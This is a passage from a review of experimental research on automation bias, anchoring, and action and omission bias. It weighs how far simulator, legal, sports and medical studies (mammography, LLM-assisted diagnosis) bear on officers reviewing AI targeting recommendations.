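Skitka's conclusion also looks too simple in light of some later work. Researchers recorded which data people opened before accepting a wrong diagnosis. Some of these people had not checked, some had seen the contradiction and discounted it, and others had opened the right data without taking it in. In their trust game, Klingbeil and colleagues likewise found people deferring to an AI after seeing the evidence against its advice. An analyst who has opened the footage of the bakery may therefore not have considered it, and no one could tell from a log of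 her clicks whether she had.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to do well, and more to the rest. As long as the machine works, this does no harm, which encourages the person to check it even less. When the machine fails, the person may not look at all, or may look without taking in what they see. After noticing a failure, the person gives the machine somewhat more attention.

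In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Complacency disappeared when watching the engine was their only task. Because attention is limited, it can be sensible to watch a reliable machine less closely, but people make a mistake when they watch it too little.

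Skitka tested whether a second reviewer makes up for a first reviewer's inattention, which matters for people who check targets. In a version of the cockpit task, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. On average they obeyed 3.25 of six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and the pairs did not do significantly better than the students working alone. If each person caught about 46 per cent of the wrong directives and two people checked independently, a pair should have caught about 71 per cent, so the partners evidently did not provide two independent checks.

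The second student in each pair, however, had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. A reviewer with no other duties might do better, but many people in a targeting cell, like that student, have other work to do.

Alberdi (2009), drawing on a case study of computer support in health care, objects to the word "over-reliance" because it makes all these failures sound like misplaced trust. Organizations then usually respond with more training or a new procedure, even when the cause lies elsewhere. For example, an analyst might miss an unflagged clinic because she has forty other folders open, and training her on when to trust computers would not reduce that workload.

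### Does a more reliable aid cause worse errors?

If people stop checking a machine that usually works, its rare failures should be more dangerous than the frequent failures of an unreliable one. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tested this in a simulated process-control plant. An aid diagnosed several faults in a row correctly, then without warning gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Both failures made participants slower and less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more.

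*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment on a task resembling targeting. In this "sensor-to-shooter" task, 18 participants had to choose quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. Some of the aids organised the information, and others ranked or recommended pairings. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Errors by the 80 per cent aids harmed decisions more when the aid had recommended a pairing than when it had only organised the information. With the 60 per cent aids, both kinds of error harmed performance.

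A wrong output can do more damage when the aid is usually right, because operators are more likely to accept it, but a less reliable aid is not necessarily safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators accept 60 per cent of the errors of an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the errors of an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 recommendations from each, they would accept 12 wrong ones from the first aid and 16 from the second, because the second makes twice as many errors.

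The pattern is also far from universal, because people can turn against an aid quickly. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Jovchevski and colleagues cite this work to show that people initially expect a lot of the machine, but students who had seen the aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids, a reaction known as algorithm aversion.

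People may trust an aid too much if they have never seen it fail, and too little if they have just seen it fail. Simulations usually show participants whether they were right, or at least put the correct answer somewhere on the screen. In war, an analyst may never learn that a target was a civilian, so she has no reason to trust the system less after the mistake.

Telling people in advance how reliable the automation is can partly replace this experience. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied a device that a soldier uses to send a signal to a distant person. If that person carries a working transponder, the device reports a friend. Otherwise it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a comrade whose transponder is broken. The soldier needs to know how often an "unknown" is an enemy, which is a positive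 predictive value.

The experimenters varied this reliability for 24 participants and told half of them what it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. How much participants relied on the device's feedback was related to their trust in it, but not to their beliefs about its reliability. Researchers therefore have to observe what officers do with a system's output, not just ask how accurate they think it is, as Skitka's students also illustrate.

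A single reliability figure works in a simulator because the experimenter controls how many enemies appear, but in the field that share would vary.

### Describing a situation and recommending an action

Several researchers have found that aids which recommend an action do more harm when wrong than aids which describe the situation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icy conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but the two stalls require conflicting responses. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, which can make a tail stall worse.

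In a simulator study of in-flight icing, nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. Both displays improved performance when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those without an aid, and the drop was largest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

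One plausible reason is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. A pilot who reads "lower the nose" doesn't have to work out a response, and so may be less likely to notice.

The evidence does not show that aids that only describe the situation are safe. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong status displays also did harm, though in groups of only nine participants, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that a poor information aid also worsened decisions. Descriptions are also harder to separate from recommendations in targeting than in a cockpit. "Ice on the tail" describes a condition and leaves the pilot with several things to consider. "Fighter" is also a description, but if the rules of engagement permit attacks on fighters, the label works much like a recommendation to attack.

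In Skitka's cockpit task, the wrong directives used to measure commission errors usually told students to act when the gauges showed that no action was needed. The false engine fire also called for unnecessary action. In both cases, people may have obeyed because they preferred to act, not because the instruction came from a machine.

Skitka separated the two explanations with another imagined scenario, in which 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor. For half, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges were normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated a fault and the computer reported none. The first group followed the computer in about 68 per cent of choices, and the second followed the gauges in about 69 per cent. Students tended to choose the shutdown whether the computer or the gauges indicated a need for it.

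In a similar scenario about an overheating car, participants were also more willing to follow the source that called for action. Some of what the early studies counted as automation bias may therefore have been a readiness to act. It may also have been prudence, since a needless shutdown cuts off electricity for hours, while an overheating core could be much worse. A fairer test of deference to machines would include wrong recommendations to wait, but the simulator studies contain very few.

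### False alarms and missed targets

An alerting system can raise false alarms or miss real events, and its designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), uses signal detection theory to separate a system's sensitivity, or how well it distinguishes real events from harmless ones, from its threshold, or how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses without changing the system's sensitivity.

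In the invented town of 10,000 adults, 200 of them fighters, 27 per cent of the system's flags were right. With a stricter threshold, the system might flag 60 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the others. That would give 120 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so 55 per cent would be right. But the system would miss 80 fighters instead of 20.

People react differently to false alarms and misses. They respond less readily to an alarm after many false ones. If the system often misses events, they stop treating silence as a sign that all is well and watch the raw data themselves, which takes attention from other work. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while a cockpit display warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less but tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe took this as an argument for accepting some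 false alerts, because a system prone to misses had other drawbacks.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that a reliable aid helped air traffic controllers detect conflicts between aircraft better and sooner, while an imperfect one made their performance significantly worse. Performance tended to be worse with aids that missed conflicts than with aids that raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal. By contrast, Wickens and colleagues interpreted earlier research on alarms as showing that false alarms cause more trouble than misses. The simulations do not support a general rule about which kind of error is worse.

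How much an analyst should distrust an alarm after false alarms also depends on how accurate it is. If 27 per cent of flags are right, an analyst who takes each flag less seriously than she did on her first day may have become better calibrated. But she would be wrong to stop opening the folders, because the flags could then no longer help her find the 180 fighters who were flagged. A count of ignored flags would not distinguish between the two cases.

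Misses are harder to study because people may not know that anything is missing. In the process-control experiment, participants whose aid gave no diagnosis were still trying to diagnose a fault, which may be partly why missing advice did less damage than wrong advice. A planner whose map omits a clinic has no such prompt, whereas participants in Skitka's task could at least see the gauge in its red zone.

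In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999), military personnel searched simulated terrain for targets, using a display that sometimes marked a target's location. The marks helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unmarked, unexpected targets, even though these had a higher priority. In a later study, Yeh and Wickens found that less reliable marks reduced both the benefit and the cost.

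Even a correct cue can lead to an omission error. A system that correctly identifies an armed man on a roof can draw everyone's eyes there and make a family in the courtyard harder to notice. Testing how accurately the system recognises armed men would not reveal this error, because the system was never meant to flag the family.

### Too many missiles for one operator

Some errors with decision support can be explained without a theory of bias. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* describes a US Navy plan to let commanders redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Earlier Tomahawks were fire-and-forget weapons, so designers had no experienced operators to observe when working out what support the job required.

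Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a missile-control simulation and tested 42 Navy personnel on it. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and reassigned them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain estimated that performance begins to suffer when an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

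An operator near that limit may accept a recommendation only because they lack time. To separate workload from bias, researchers have to give the same people the same recommendations with more time, or fewer recommendations in the same time.

The 70 per cent figure comes from a particular simulation and cannot be used to determine how many strike nominations an officer can review. But it suggests that workload is a practical measure, because a force could record how busy its reviewers are before it has agreed on how many of their approvals were mistakes.

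### From the simulator to the target folder

Participants' decisions in these simulations could not kill anyone. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and even airline pilots know that an error in a simulator will not cause a real crash. Real stakes might make officers check more carefully, but might also make them more eager to share responsibility with a machine or less willing to let a suspected attacker go. The simulations cannot show which effect is larger. Kahn and colleagues look at military systems in service, including the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, where the stakes were real but nobody could rerun the event without the automation.

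Participants in these experiments also had no superior waiting for a list of targets, and their careers usually didn't depend on agreeing with the system. The accountability that Mosier and colleagues created had no significant effect, but it was milder than what an officer faces. In a headquarters, accountability can make officers more or less likely to accept recommendations, depending on whether they have to justify rejecting or approving them.

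The biggest gap between these simulations and military use is in the kind of error. In Skitka's experiments, the researchers chose when the aid would fail, and an infallible gauge contradicted it each time. A machine-learning system tends to fail where the evidence is misleading, and the same evidence can mislead the person who checks it. For example, software may label a baker suspicious because he often phones his brother, who is a fighter. An analyst who reads the phone records to verify the label finds the same calls, so she could check with full attention and no undue trust in the machine and still approve him as a target.

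## Experiments on anchoring and on the preference for action

Simulator studies seldom separate deference to a machine from anchoring or from a preference for acting. Psychologists have tested anchoring and the preference for acting separately, using dice, court files, penalty kicks and hypothetical illnesses. Hardly any of this work involved soldiers or weapons, so how well the findings apply to targeting depends on how closely each task resembles a decision on whether to strike.

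### Numbers that carry no information

The best-known anchoring experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

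Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, explains why the wheel is useful. People asked whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died may suppose that the questioner chose 75 for a reason, so it is sensible for them to move their estimate towards it. A number from a wheel carries no information about the answer, so it should not change their estimate at all.

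*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three similar experiments on German legal professionals. In the first, 42 of them read the file of a rape case and imagined a journalist asking whether the sentence would be above or below a given number of years, which was one for half of them and three for the other half. In the second, 39 sentenced a shoplifter after reading a prosecutor's demand that the researchers said they had picked at random. In the third, 52 rolled a pair of loaded dice and treated the total as the prosecutor's demand. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the high and low numbers carried over into the answers.

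| Where the number came from | The two numbers | Typical answers | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 per cent | 36% |
| Journalist's question | 12 and 36 months | 25.4 and 33.4 months | 33% |
| Demand described as random | 3 and 9 months | 4.0 and 6.1 months | 34% |
| Dice | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 42% |

Experienced lawyers did no better than inexperienced ones. In a fourth study, a high demand made incriminating arguments come to mind more easily, which may explain this result. If planners think the same way, a low casualty forecast will bring to mind reasons why a house might be empty. Telling them to adjust further from the forecast would not help them think of reasons why it might be occupied.

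Only about 20 to 26 people saw each number in the legal experiments, so the percentages are rough. Anchoring in general has replicated very well. In the *Many Labs* project, Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples to estimate quantities such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, and found stronger anchoring than in the original study. But participants could have taken the anchors as hints about the answer. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) showed people a visibly random price and asked how much money they would accept for a bottle of wine. The price had no reliable effect, even in a large sample. It is therefore less certain that people anchor on a number they know to be random, and this may differ between pricing wine and sentencing a thief.

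### Advice from a machine

Unlike a roll of the dice, a system's forecast usually contains some information. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) used two experiments to try to find out whether people anchor on AI advice. Collins reviews both in detail.

In the first experiment, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using facts such as their past performance and their parents' education. A statistical model gave a prediction for each student. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85 per cent accurate and chose 15 practice cases that supported this claim. In the 36 test cases it was only 58 per cent accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its predictions. Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds per case. Those with the most time disagreed more often with the reversed predictions, and Rastogi and colleagues concluded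 that time helps people move away from an anchor.

Collins notes that the effect seems barely significant and that a pass-or-fail answer cannot show how far someone has adjusted. A worker who disagrees with the model may have started from its prediction and adjusted away from it, or she may follow the model by default unless she sees a clear reason not to.

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a worse model by leaving out three important facts that the workers could see, including how long each student studied. The model was about 60 per cent accurate, but they again told the workers it was 85 per cent. When the model was wrong, a group working without its advice did better than every group that had it, and Rastogi and colleagues count the difference as harm from anchoring. Collins objects that the groups with advice did much better when the model was right. They could have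 avoided the harm only by ignoring advice they had good reason to trust.

A calculation supports his view. Suppose a worker is right 60 per cent of the time, passes and failures are equally common, and her errors are independent of the model's. If she believes the model is 85 per cent accurate, then whenever they disagree she should think there is a 79 per cent chance that the model is right, so following it is the correct choice given what she knows. If the model's real accuracy is 60 per cent, the chance is 50 per cent, and deferring does not lower her accuracy on average. This fits the finding that overall accuracy was about the same in every group. Giving workers more time when the model was unsure did not help much either. Whatever led workers to follow fewer wrong predictions also led them to follow fewer right ones.

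"Anchoring" is therefore probably the wrong name for what these workers did. An officer could still make the same mistake if a manufacturer advertises an accuracy figure measured on easier cases, and a correct figure would then help more than a warning about bias. Another result is less comforting for targeting. The workers knew things the model did not, as an analyst with footage of a bakery would, but they did no better with the model's help than the model did alone.

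Collins thinks that people usually depart too far from good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let participants alter a statistical model's forecasts. In Collins's reanalysis of their data, people who could change each forecast by a small amount made the forecasts neither more nor less accurate on balance, while people who could change ten forecasts by any amount made them less accurate. These results support staying close to a system's recommendations when it has proved better than its users, but nobody can assume this of a targeting system whose errors are not counted.

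The anchor can come from something other than the machine. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath asked 400 online participants to search for the best of 576 combinations of settings on two dials. After two rounds alone, each participant shared the dials with an AI helper. Half of the participants could see the highest value available. Half of all participants tried to gain points, and the other half tried to lose as few as possible.

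Both the visible value and the framing affected how people worked with the helper. Some participants, especially those trying to avoid losses, trusted the helper too much and ended up with worse settings. But the visible value was true and showed people whether to keep searching, so it was reasonable for them to be influenced by it. The framing result is more relevant to strikes, because software can present a departing target as a potential gain or as an opportunity about to be lost.

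Language models raise a further problem because they can give advice on questions that have no agreed correct answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label texts in subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. Nobody can say whether the labels moved too far, but the model's score went up when the researchers graded it against them. A force would overrate a system in the same way if it measured the system's accuracy against folders that analysts had completed with the system's help.

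A person's estimate can also anchor the model. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the models' answers shifted towards numbers in the prompt, and that simple instructions to ignore those numbers were not enough to prevent this. If a planner includes a rough guess of ten deaths when asking a model for an estimate, the model's answer may therefore be closer to ten than it would otherwise have been.

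### Separating anchoring from learning

To show anchoring, a researcher has to know how far a figure should shift people's judgments. A random number should not shift them at all. When the figure is informative, the researcher can present the same evidence in two orders.

*Human Biases and Errors*, a brief on decision support by Kodilkar, an Indian Army colonel, contains an invented example that can serve as a test for anchoring. In a hundred reports, the estimated number of artillery rounds needed to weaken an enemy position is 300, and in another hundred it is 500. If all the reports are equally good, the combined estimate should be 400, whichever set is read first. If officers who read the lower figures first answer 350, and those who read the higher figures first answer 450, both groups have given the first reports too much weight. Kodilkar uses the example to argue that software can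 become anchored to its early training data, but it applies equally well to people.

His historical example is weaker. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies fed the German command false evidence that the invasion would come at Calais, where the Germans already expected it. Kodilkar calls the result anchoring, but someone who believes a good forgery may be weighing the evidence correctly. To establish anchoring, a historian would have to show that the Germans gave too little weight to the genuine reports about Normandy, given everything else they had seen.

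Researchers can also vary how reliable the forecasting system is and measure the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from their initial estimate to the forecast that a person moves. A planner who gives the same weight to forecasts from a poor system as to those from a good one is not treating the forecasts as evidence.

### Acting when waiting is better

*Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli et al., 2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. A goalkeeper has to choose a direction at about the moment of the kick, and nearly always jumps.

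| Goalkeeper's choice | Times chosen | Saves | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
| Stay in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |
| Jump right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |

Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for 6 per cent of penalty kicks, although 29 per cent of the kicks went there. Bar-Eli and colleagues attribute this to a norm that goalkeepers should jump, which makes conceding a goal feel worse to one who stood still.

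The inference is weaker than the table suggests. Six saves out of 18 are compatible with a true rate between about 16 and 56 per cent. The goalkeepers who stayed may also have had a reason to expect a central kick. When they stayed, 10 of the 18 kicks went to the centre, compared with 27 per cent when they jumped. They saved six of the ten central kicks. If kicks had gone to the centre at the usual rate, staying would have saved about 17 per cent, against 12 per cent for jumping left and 11 per cent for jumping right. Staying is still best, but only by a few percentage points, and the estimate depends on ten kicks.

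Kickers would also adapt if goalkeepers stayed in the centre more often. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues and found that players' choices were consistent with both sides playing well against each other. An enemy can adapt too, for instance by moving quickly once it learns that a force tends to wait. In other respects the comparison with targeting is poor, because a goalkeeper who jumps the wrong way injures nobody and cannot postpone the decision, whereas a strike can sometimes be postponed.

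Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, suggest that people may prefer action out of habit. Acting is often sensible because people learn from the result and show others that they are making an effort, but they also act when these reasons do not apply. In surveys about hypothetical environmental problems, participants preferred bringing about an improvement to preventing an equal deterioration, even though an arbitrary ordering of events determined which was which. This shows that participants liked visible results, but it is weak evidence that they disliked waiting, because both options were useful actions.

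*Cure Me Even If It Kills Me* (Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2005) tested the preference for action more directly. Participants imagined that they had a cancer which carried a 5 per cent risk of death if left untreated. Surgery would raise the risk to 10 per cent, yet 65 per cent of those offered it chose it. When the treatment was a medicine with the same risk, 38 per cent chose it.

Waiting was clearly better under the odds the researchers set, so choosing to act was action bias in the strict sense, unless participants did not believe the figures. The gap between surgery and medicine suggests that people are especially drawn to an action that removes the threat, as a strike does. But the participants were members of the public imagining their own illness, and they had no training in when to wait.

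Real doctors have also recommended a lot of needless treatment. In a 1934 study by the American Child Health Association, 611 of 1,000 New York schoolchildren had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 45 per cent of them. A second group of doctors examined the children the first group had judged healthy and recommended it for 46 per cent. A third group examined those who remained and recommended it for 44 per cent, which left 65 children with no recommendation for surgery.

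The doctors may have had an urge to operate, but they may instead have assumed that about half of any group of children needed the operation, or disagreed so much that each new examination was close to a coin toss. Either of the last two would be a serious problem for a target board that lets staff resubmit rejected nominations. If the board approves 45 per cent of the nominations it reviews in each round, it will have approved 83 per cent of the original list after three rounds, even if none of its members favours action.

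### Restraint when acting kills

Experiments on omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, point in the opposite direction. In a scenario from Spranca, Minsk and Baron's *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), a tennis player knows that a salad dressing will make his rival ill. In one version he recommends it, and in another he says nothing while the rival orders it himself. The player's intention and the outcome are the same in both, but many participants judged the recommendation more immoral. They tended to think that silence had not caused the illness. In other scenarios, a few participants accepted a greater harm to avoid causing one by acting.

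Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, found the same tendency in decisions that risked death. Many participants hesitated to give a child a hypothetical vaccine that could itself kill, even when the disease was much more likely to do so. These people count a death as a greater loss when they have caused it. An officer who thought like them would set a higher strike threshold, the probability above which striking is better than waiting, and so demand stronger evidence before a strike than the expected casualties alone would justify.

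Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) replicated the first experiment by Spranca and colleagues with 313 participants. A meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) found omission bias across 21 samples, with larger effects on judgments of morality and blame than on decisions. The research is therefore a better guide to how others will judge a commander than to what he will do. But he may anticipate their judgment, and holding fire is safer for him if a board of inquiry investigates mistaken strikes more thoroughly than missed opportunities.

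A previous loss can reverse the usual tendency to expect more regret from acting than from doing nothing. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, asked people to imagine football coaches whose teams lost. Participants normally expected a coach who had changed his team to feel more regret than one who had left it alone. If the team had also lost its previous match, they expected the coach who had changed nothing to feel more regret. A commander whose unit lost soldiers that morning may similarly expect to regret waiting more than striking.

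Omission bias also depends on roles. In experiments by Haidt and Baron (1996), people judged harmful acts and harmful omissions more alike when the person who caused or allowed the harm had authority over the victim or a close bond with them. An officer responsible for a convoy can hardly treat an attack on it as something that merely happened while he waited, but he has no such bond with the family in the house next to the target. His omission bias could therefore be weak for deaths among his own troops and still strong for the civilians his missile would kill.

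### Where the claim about military personnel comes from

Although this evidence is mixed, Viveros Álvarez (2024) confidently claims that military personnel who work with a machine under time pressure "typically privilege action over non-action" and do not check its output properly. She calls this automation bias in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law and Policy blog.

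The quoted words come from Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris about Israel's Gospel system. They were describing operators who do not know what data a targeting system uses or how often it succeeds. They cite no study or figures for the preference, and add only that it has "likely proven true" in the Gaza campaign, which was then about two months old.

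Their post also mentions a longer article on the same concerns, which appears to be Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion*. That article is mostly about autonomous weapons and argues mainly from the history of systematic killing and from moral philosophy. It cites work by Cummings and by Noel Sharkey on automation bias, but it neither claims nor measures a general preference for action among operators. The post seems to lead to no other source on such a preference.

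The first blog post made the claim about operators of opaque systems, and the second extended it to military personnel in general. The second also wrongly called the effect automation bias, which would lead people to accept advice to wait as well. Qalyoen (2026), in the bachelor's thesis *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*, writes more cautiously that fast recommendations may amplify action bias in war. This is also a hypothesis, and the thesis includes no measurements to support it.

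Renic and Schwarz describe ways in which a system could increase killing without a preference for action. One is routinisation, an idea they borrow from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. When an organisation divides killing into small procedural tasks, people have fewer decisions to make and so fewer occasions for moral doubt. An analyst who confirms a name and a planner who selects a bomb may each do their part without asking whether to strike at all.

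Incentives could have the same effect. In Vietnam, the US military treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress, which rewarded units for killing and for defining the enemy broadly. An officer who strikes because his superiors count strikes is responding to their policy, which better training in judgment would not change.

No published experiment appears to have measured action bias in AI-assisted targeting. The closest evidence suggests restraint. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when collateral damage was high. Omission bias, ordinary distrust of machines, or respect for the legal limit on civilian harm could each explain this pattern.

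Measuring a preference for action properly would require cases with known odds and stakes. Waiting would be the better choice in half of them, and striking would be better by the same margin in the other half. Within each half, the system would recommend striking as often as waiting. Officers who strike in 30 per cent of the cases where they should wait, but wait in 10 per cent of the cases where they should strike, lean towards action. A second group with an error rate of 30 per cent in both kinds of case would have poor judgment but no preference for either option. A study that counts only mistaken strikes would report the same 30 per cent for both groups.

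### Collateral damage estimates and strike timing

Anchoring probably carries over to collateral damage estimates. Like the lawyers, who were professionals working in their own field, planners have to produce a number under uncertainty. Figures that no longer describe the house, or never did, are more worrying than the software's current forecast, which ought to influence planners if it is good. Such figures include a default value or a forecast from before a second family arrived. If estimates shifted by a third of the difference between anchors, defaults of 2 and 12 deaths would lead to estimates more than three deaths apart for the same house. Nobody knows whether the effect on planners is that strong. It could be weaker because they follow a set method, or because they may have better information than a court file provides.

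Planners may also anchor on the number of expected deaths above which a strike needs higher approval, although this number does not depend on who lives in a particular house. Their estimates should not change when a headquarters changes the number. If they do, the cause may be anchoring, or planners may be deliberately writing figures just below the limit to keep the decision at their own level. A researcher could separate the two by also asking for estimates that have no effect on who approves the strike. Anchoring would still pull these estimates towards the limit, but planners would gain nothing by deliberately adjusting them.

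The experiments do not support a general presumption that officers strike too soon. The cancer study makes a bias towards striking plausible when a strike would remove a threat, and the goalkeeper study adds a little support for this where colleagues expect action. Omission bias makes undue restraint plausible when the officer's own missile would kill bystanders. Many strikes would both remove a threat and kill bystanders, and no experiment has shown which of these has more influence on a trained officer.

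When an officer decides may also depend on what the system shows first. If the software sets a countdown to 20 minutes by default, the officer may anchor on that number and decide too early, even though he has no wish to hurry. Researchers could test for this by varying the default at random. This would be much easier than an experiment on action bias, because it would not require agreement on how much a successful strike is worth.

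## Doctors, judges and officials using algorithmic advice

Like targeting officers, radiologists, judges and welfare officials often receive a software assessment of a person and then accept or reject it. Unlike the students in the cockpit simulators, these professionals judge cases from their own field, and some researchers have used records of decisions that had real consequences.

### Mammograms with planted errors

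Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that guides what doctors do next. Each image came with a suggested category, presented as AI output but chosen by the researchers. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

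| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 images, or 70 per cent. The very experienced radiologists did about as well, and the other two groups would have scored better by copying every suggestion.

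The drop from 80 to 20 per cent overstates the harm from bad suggestions, because it compares them with good suggestions rather than with none. Nobody in the experiment read the images without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been right 60 per cent of the time alone, then good suggestions raised her accuracy by 20 percentage points and bad ones lowered it by 40. She also had a reason to trust the system. After seeing ten correct suggestions in a row, someone with no prior opinion of it could reasonably have estimated its accuracy at about 92 per cent.

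For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases, including 40 cancers, first alone and, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked suspicious regions and scored them out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) gives the results. Of the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the median reader found 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the software. These additional misses are omission errors. With the software, the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change may not explain the loss of almost half the detections, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

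False alarms had a different effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the software wrongly marked, readers cleared 39 per cent with the software and 21 per cent without it. Taib and colleagues suggest that people can dismiss false prompts. But a prompt with a low score may reassure a reader. On one healthy mammogram, the software scored three regions at 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there when working alone, and two did so with the software. A reader who took 35 per cent to mean "probably nothing" was following the software, even though the researchers counted the prompt as a false alarm.

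The 21 per cent also suggests that independent checks may miss the software's errors, because these readers had already erred about four times in five on the images that the software misread.

False alarms did mislead some readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, in which nine people examined brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans unremarkable on their own, but only 7 of 30 when the software had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The figures are rough because each group probably had three members. Together with the NHS results, they suggest that experience protects people better against false alarms than against the software's failure to flag a problem.

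### Doctors advised by a language model

A language model gives reasons as well as the kind of mark or number a mammography reader gets, and those reasons could make a mistake easier to spot or more convincing. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

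The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because the average includes cases without errors and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the doctors who consulted it, and only on the altered cases, the difference for those doctors on those cases would have been around 40 points. As in the mammogram experiment, no group worked without advice, so part of the gap is the benefit of correct recommendations.

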